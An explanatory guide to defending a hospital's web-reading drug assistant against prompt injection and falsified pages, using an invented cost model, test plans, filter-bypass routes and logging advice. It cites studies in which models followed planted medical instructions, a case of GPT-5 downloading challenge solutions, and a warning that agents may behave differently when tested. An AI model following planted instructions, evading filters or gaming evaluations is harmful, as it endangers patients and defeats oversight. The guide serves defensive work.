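Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that answers its staff's questions about drugs, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. The assistant searches the web and reads 15 pages for each question. It can't prescribe drugs or open patient records, and staff decide what to do with its answers. The hospital wants to keep out hostile pages, meaning pages with planted instructions or deliberately falsified drug advice.

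The hospital is choosing between two designs. The first leaves the whole web open and screens every page with a content filter. The second uses the same filter but adds an allowlist of drug regulators, medical journals and similar sites. The case is invented, and every input in the table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Questions a day | 2,000 |
| Pages read for each question | 15 |
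| Hostile pages on the open web | 1 in 20,000 |
| Hostile pages the content filter catches | 90% |
| Harmless pages the content filter refuses | 0.25% |
| Effect of the allowlist on hostile pages | 20 times rarer |
| Chance that a hostile page the model reads changes its answer | 4% |
| Chance that a changed answer harms a patient | 1 in 10 |
| Loss for each patient harmed | $500,000 |
| Questions the allowed sites can't answer | 1%, each costing $8 of staff time |
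| Upkeep of the allowlist | $40 a day |

The assumed share of hostile pages is about six times what Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, but their count was a minimum. Their data support the idea that an allowlist helps, though the factor of 20 is still a guess. Planted instructions were rarer on highly ranked sites. They also found relatively low rates on banking and air travel sites, which they attributed to tighter controls.

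### Choosing between the designs

The assistant reads 30,000 pages a day (2,000 × 15), of which 1.5 are hostile if the whole web is open.

| Each day | Content filter only | Allowlist and content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages the assistant meets | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| Hostile pages that get through | 0.15, or about one a week | 0.0075, or one every 133 days |
| Harmless pages refused by the content filter | About 75 | About 75 |
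| Expected loss from hostile pages | $300 | $15 |
| Cost of the allowlist | $0 | $200 |

The expected loss from one hostile page that gets through is 0.04 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $2,000. The decision rule, q × L × r > v, compares the harm prevented with the value lost on each blocked visit. Multiplying both sides by the number of visits the allowlist blocks in a day gives daily totals, which are easier to estimate. The allowlist prevents $285 of expected harm a day and costs $200, so the hospital should use it.

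The margin is small, and a change in any one of several assumptions would reverse the choice.

| Assumption | Value used | The allowlist stops being worthwhile if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages on the open web | 1 in 20,000 | Rarer than 1 in 28,500 |
| Hostile pages the content filter catches | 90% | Above 93% |
| Effect of the allowlist | 20 times rarer | Less than 3 times rarer |
| Chance that a hostile page changes the answer | 4% | Below 2.8% |
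| Loss for each patient harmed | $500,000 | Below about $350,000 |
| Questions the allowed sites can't answer | 1% | Above about 1.5% |

Any factor above 3 gives the same choice as the factor of 20. A better content filter makes an allowlist less useful because it leaves fewer hostile pages for the list to block.

The least certain input is the chance that a hostile page changes the answer. When Khodayari and colleagues gave models plain-text pages, the medium, large and commercial models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of the planted instructions, a range that includes the break-even point of 2.8%. But few of those instructions concerned medicine. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for particular clinical situations and backed some of them with invented guidelines and studies. Three small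 commercial models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated consultations (94%). In a smaller test, three leading models of 2025 recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts.

Lee and colleagues added their text to the user's message, which a model is more likely to obey than a web page, so 94% is probably too high for this case. At 94%, the allowlist would prevent about $6,700 of harm a day, while it would waste $200 a day if hostile pages never changed an answer. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, which is a better reason to choose the allowlist than the $85 margin.

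A cautious hospital could adopt an even stricter design, loading its own drug reference into a fixed document store and leaving out the web altogether. Official advice gives it reason to consider this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Drug questions are hard to describe as low-risk, even when staff make the final decision. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that planted instructions will always leave some risk, and that a system that can't tolerate it may not be a good use for a language model.

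### Tests before launch

The first test measures how many correct answers the assistant loses when the filter is on. The hospital's pharmacists write 500 questions with agreed answers, and the assistant answers each one with the filter on and with it off. The questions should resemble those the staff ask. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, likewise recommend that hospitals test models on cases typical of the department that will use them. Both runs should start from the same saved search results, because a change in the results could look like an effect of the filter.

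Only the questions whose result changes give evidence about the filter's effect. Suppose that 12 answers are right only with the filter off and 5 are right only with it on. If the filter had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 10, which has almost the same proportions, would happen about one time in 40. The pharmacists may therefore need more questions to tell a small loss from chance.

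The second test checks whether text from blocked sources reaches the model. Testers set up websites that the filter should refuse and put a harmless marker on each page, such as the storage temperature of a made-up drug. They ask the assistant for that temperature, then search its context and its answer for the marker. If the marker is in the context, the filter let the page through, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

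The testers should first run this test with the filter off. If the assistant can't find the page without the filter, the page's absence from the context later doesn't show that the filter works. A public search engine may take weeks to list a new site, so the hospital can have its own search tool add the marked pages to the results.

Each marked page should be reachable by every route an unwanted page could take:

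- a search extract, without opening the page
- a link that a user pastes
- a redirect from an allowed site
- a copy in a web archive, a translation service or a search engine's cache
- a shell command, if the assistant can run them
- an unusual spelling of the address, with capital letters or a final dot

When a marker gets through, the software is usually missing a check, so the hospital should fix the whole route instead of blocking that one address.

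To test the content filter, the testers need hostile pages. They can start with a public collection, but they should also write new attacks with full knowledge of the filter. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that NIST's testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks they hadn't used during development. The model dates from October 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the hospital's testers can still use the same method by writing attacks with half of the drug questions and measuring success on the other half.

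The testers should include attacks with no telltale phrase, such as a false dosing guideline in ordinary medical language, because David C warns that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

They should also repeat each attack, because a model's response can vary. When NIST tried five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. NIST also recommends reporting each kind of attack separately. For the hospital, an attack that changes a dose matters far more than one that adds an advertisement, and an average would hide the difference.

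The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when tested. Testers should therefore make their questions look like ordinary ones and send them through the system that staff will use.

### How many trials are enough

If a filter catches all 300 hostile pages in a test, its true miss rate may still be above zero. Suppose the miss rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

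(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 300 trials and no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. The hospital's pharmacists may know this calculation as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes using it to estimate how common a side effect could be if no patient in a trial had it.

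The number 3 applies only when the filter misses nothing and the confidence level is 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so testers need about 460 trials without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%. If the filter misses one page, they need about 475 trials to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

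*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reports no harmful events should also explain how thoroughly they looked. For the hospital, this means checking that its software would have detected a miss. The trials also have to vary. A test with 300 copies of one attack measures only the filter's response to that attack, and 300 requests through the same redirect test only one piece of code. Even a test with 3,000 varied pages can't rule out a successful attack that someone designs after studying the filter.

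The hospital assumed that its filter misses 10% of hostile pages, so it expects about 30 misses in 300 trials. Thirty misses would be consistent with a true miss rate between about 7% and 14%. At those rates, a hostile page would get through every five to nine days without the allowlist.

The hospital can't wait for enough hostile pages to turn up in real traffic. Collecting 300 would take 200 days with the open-web design, at 1.5 a day, and about 11 years with the allowlist design. A gradual launch, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend, has the same limitation. In a ward that asks 100 questions a day, the filter would refuse about four harmless pages daily, enough to reveal a badly set filter within weeks. But the ward would encounter a hostile page only about once every two weeks on the open web, and about once every nine months with the allowlist.

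### When the filter refuses a page

At a false positive rate of 0.25%, the filter will refuse at least one harmless page for about 3.7% of questions (1 − 0.9975¹⁵). Most of these questions will get a good answer from the other pages, but the software should still tell the model about the refusal.

The notice to the model might read: "The filter blocked this page. You have not seen its contents. Use another source, or say that you could not find one." The notice should use fixed wording and leave out the page's title and any extract, because either could contain a planted instruction. It also shouldn't suggest looking for another copy of the page.

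The user needs a different message. If other pages answered the question, the assistant need only add a line below the citations stating how many pages the filter refused and whether it refused them for their source or their contents. If no page answered it, the assistant should say so at the top and give the hospital pharmacy's phone number. This follows the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. A link for reporting wrong refusals gives staff an alternative to pasting the page into the chat.

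The hospital also has to decide what happens if the filter stops working. Blocking every page is the safe choice, but staff would then get no answers from the web. A stored copy of the hospital's drug reference would let the assistant keep answering common questions until the filter is running again.

### Logs, reviews and updates

Each log entry should record:

- the question, the search query and the user's role
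- the address requested and the final address after any redirects
- the tool that fetched the page
- the exact text that reached the model
- the filter's decision and the reason for it
- the versions of the model, the filter and the source list

Checking only the citations or only the fetch tool's log would miss some pages. In another evaluation, NIST reviewed transcripts of agents attempting 40 cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5 had used solutions from the web in three instances, and in one of them it downloaded the solution with a command-line program.

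Keeping every page takes little storage. At Anthropic's average of 2,500 tokens a page and roughly four characters a token, 30,000 pages a day take up about 300 megabytes. Storing repeated pages only once would reduce this. The questions may contain details about patients, so the hospital should limit who can read the log. The assistant should not be able to change or delete entries.

Some suppliers don't make this information available. With Anthropic's hosted search, for example, the hospital couldn't keep a full record. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* suggests asking, before buying a product, what logs it offers of prompts, retrieved sources and tool actions.

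Someone also has to review the refusals. Checking all 75 wrong refusals a day would take two and a half hours at two minutes each. The reviewer can instead check every refusal that left a question unanswered, along with a random sample of the rest. With the allowlist in place, only about one in 1,100 refused pages would be hostile. Adding a few known hostile pages to the queue each week would show whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

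Source lists become outdated too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an outdated allowlist can give an agent access it was never meant to have. For example, a drug information site may close and a stranger may buy its domain. Each entry should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. An allowlist entry should stop working if nobody renews it, but a blocklist entry should stay in force until someone has checked the site again, because planted instructions often last a year or more.

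The hospital should repeat its tests whenever the model, the search provider, the filter or the assistant's tools change. A new search provider may rank different sites first or return longer extracts, which changes what the model reads even if the source list stays the same. Testing the marked pages takes little work, so the hospital can do it every day. New attacks take more work, so the hospital could run them every few months and after each major change. It should also keep the previous version of the system so that it can go back if a test fails.

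Goh and colleagues propose that developers screen incoming text, including web content, while the hospital's IT security team logs every blocked request. The IT security team and the clinical governance committee, which oversees the quality of care, would repeat the attack tests together. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is untested in real hospitals. NIST also describes open questions and barriers in monitoring AI systems after launch, so the hospital should expect to revise its procedures.

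### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An answer contains a marker or a claim from a blocked page | The page got through as a copy, a redirect or a search extract |
| An answer cites a site that isn't on the allowlist | One of the tools doesn't apply the list |
| Staff paste in the text of refused pages | The filter refuses pages they need |
| Refusals fall suddenly | The filter has stopped running, or lets pages through when it fails |
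| Refusals rise on a single site | The site has a new layout, or someone has tampered with it |
| More questions go unanswered | The allowlist is too short, or listed sites have closed to AI visitors |
| More tool calls fail | A tool has changed, or an attacker is refining an attack |
| An answer changes language or style for no clear reason | The model has followed a planted instruction |

The hospital can turn some of these signs into automatic alerts. Refusals come in clusters, so it should set the alert limits from a few weeks of its own data. If refusals were independent, a daily count averaging 75 would almost always fall between 50 and 100. The hospital shouldn't rely on the model to report planted instructions, because in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, commercial models pointed one out in only about a quarter of runs.

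Pasted pages need particular attention because they bypass the source filter. The reviewer should find out why staff wanted them. If several people paste pages from the same reputable site, the hospital should probably add that site to the allowlist.

When a hostile page gets through, the hospital can search its logs for every conversation that included the page and warn the staff who received answers in those conversations. It should also close the conversations, because the page's text may still be in the context. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the unsafe recommendation was still present at the follow-up question in 75 of 108 consultations.
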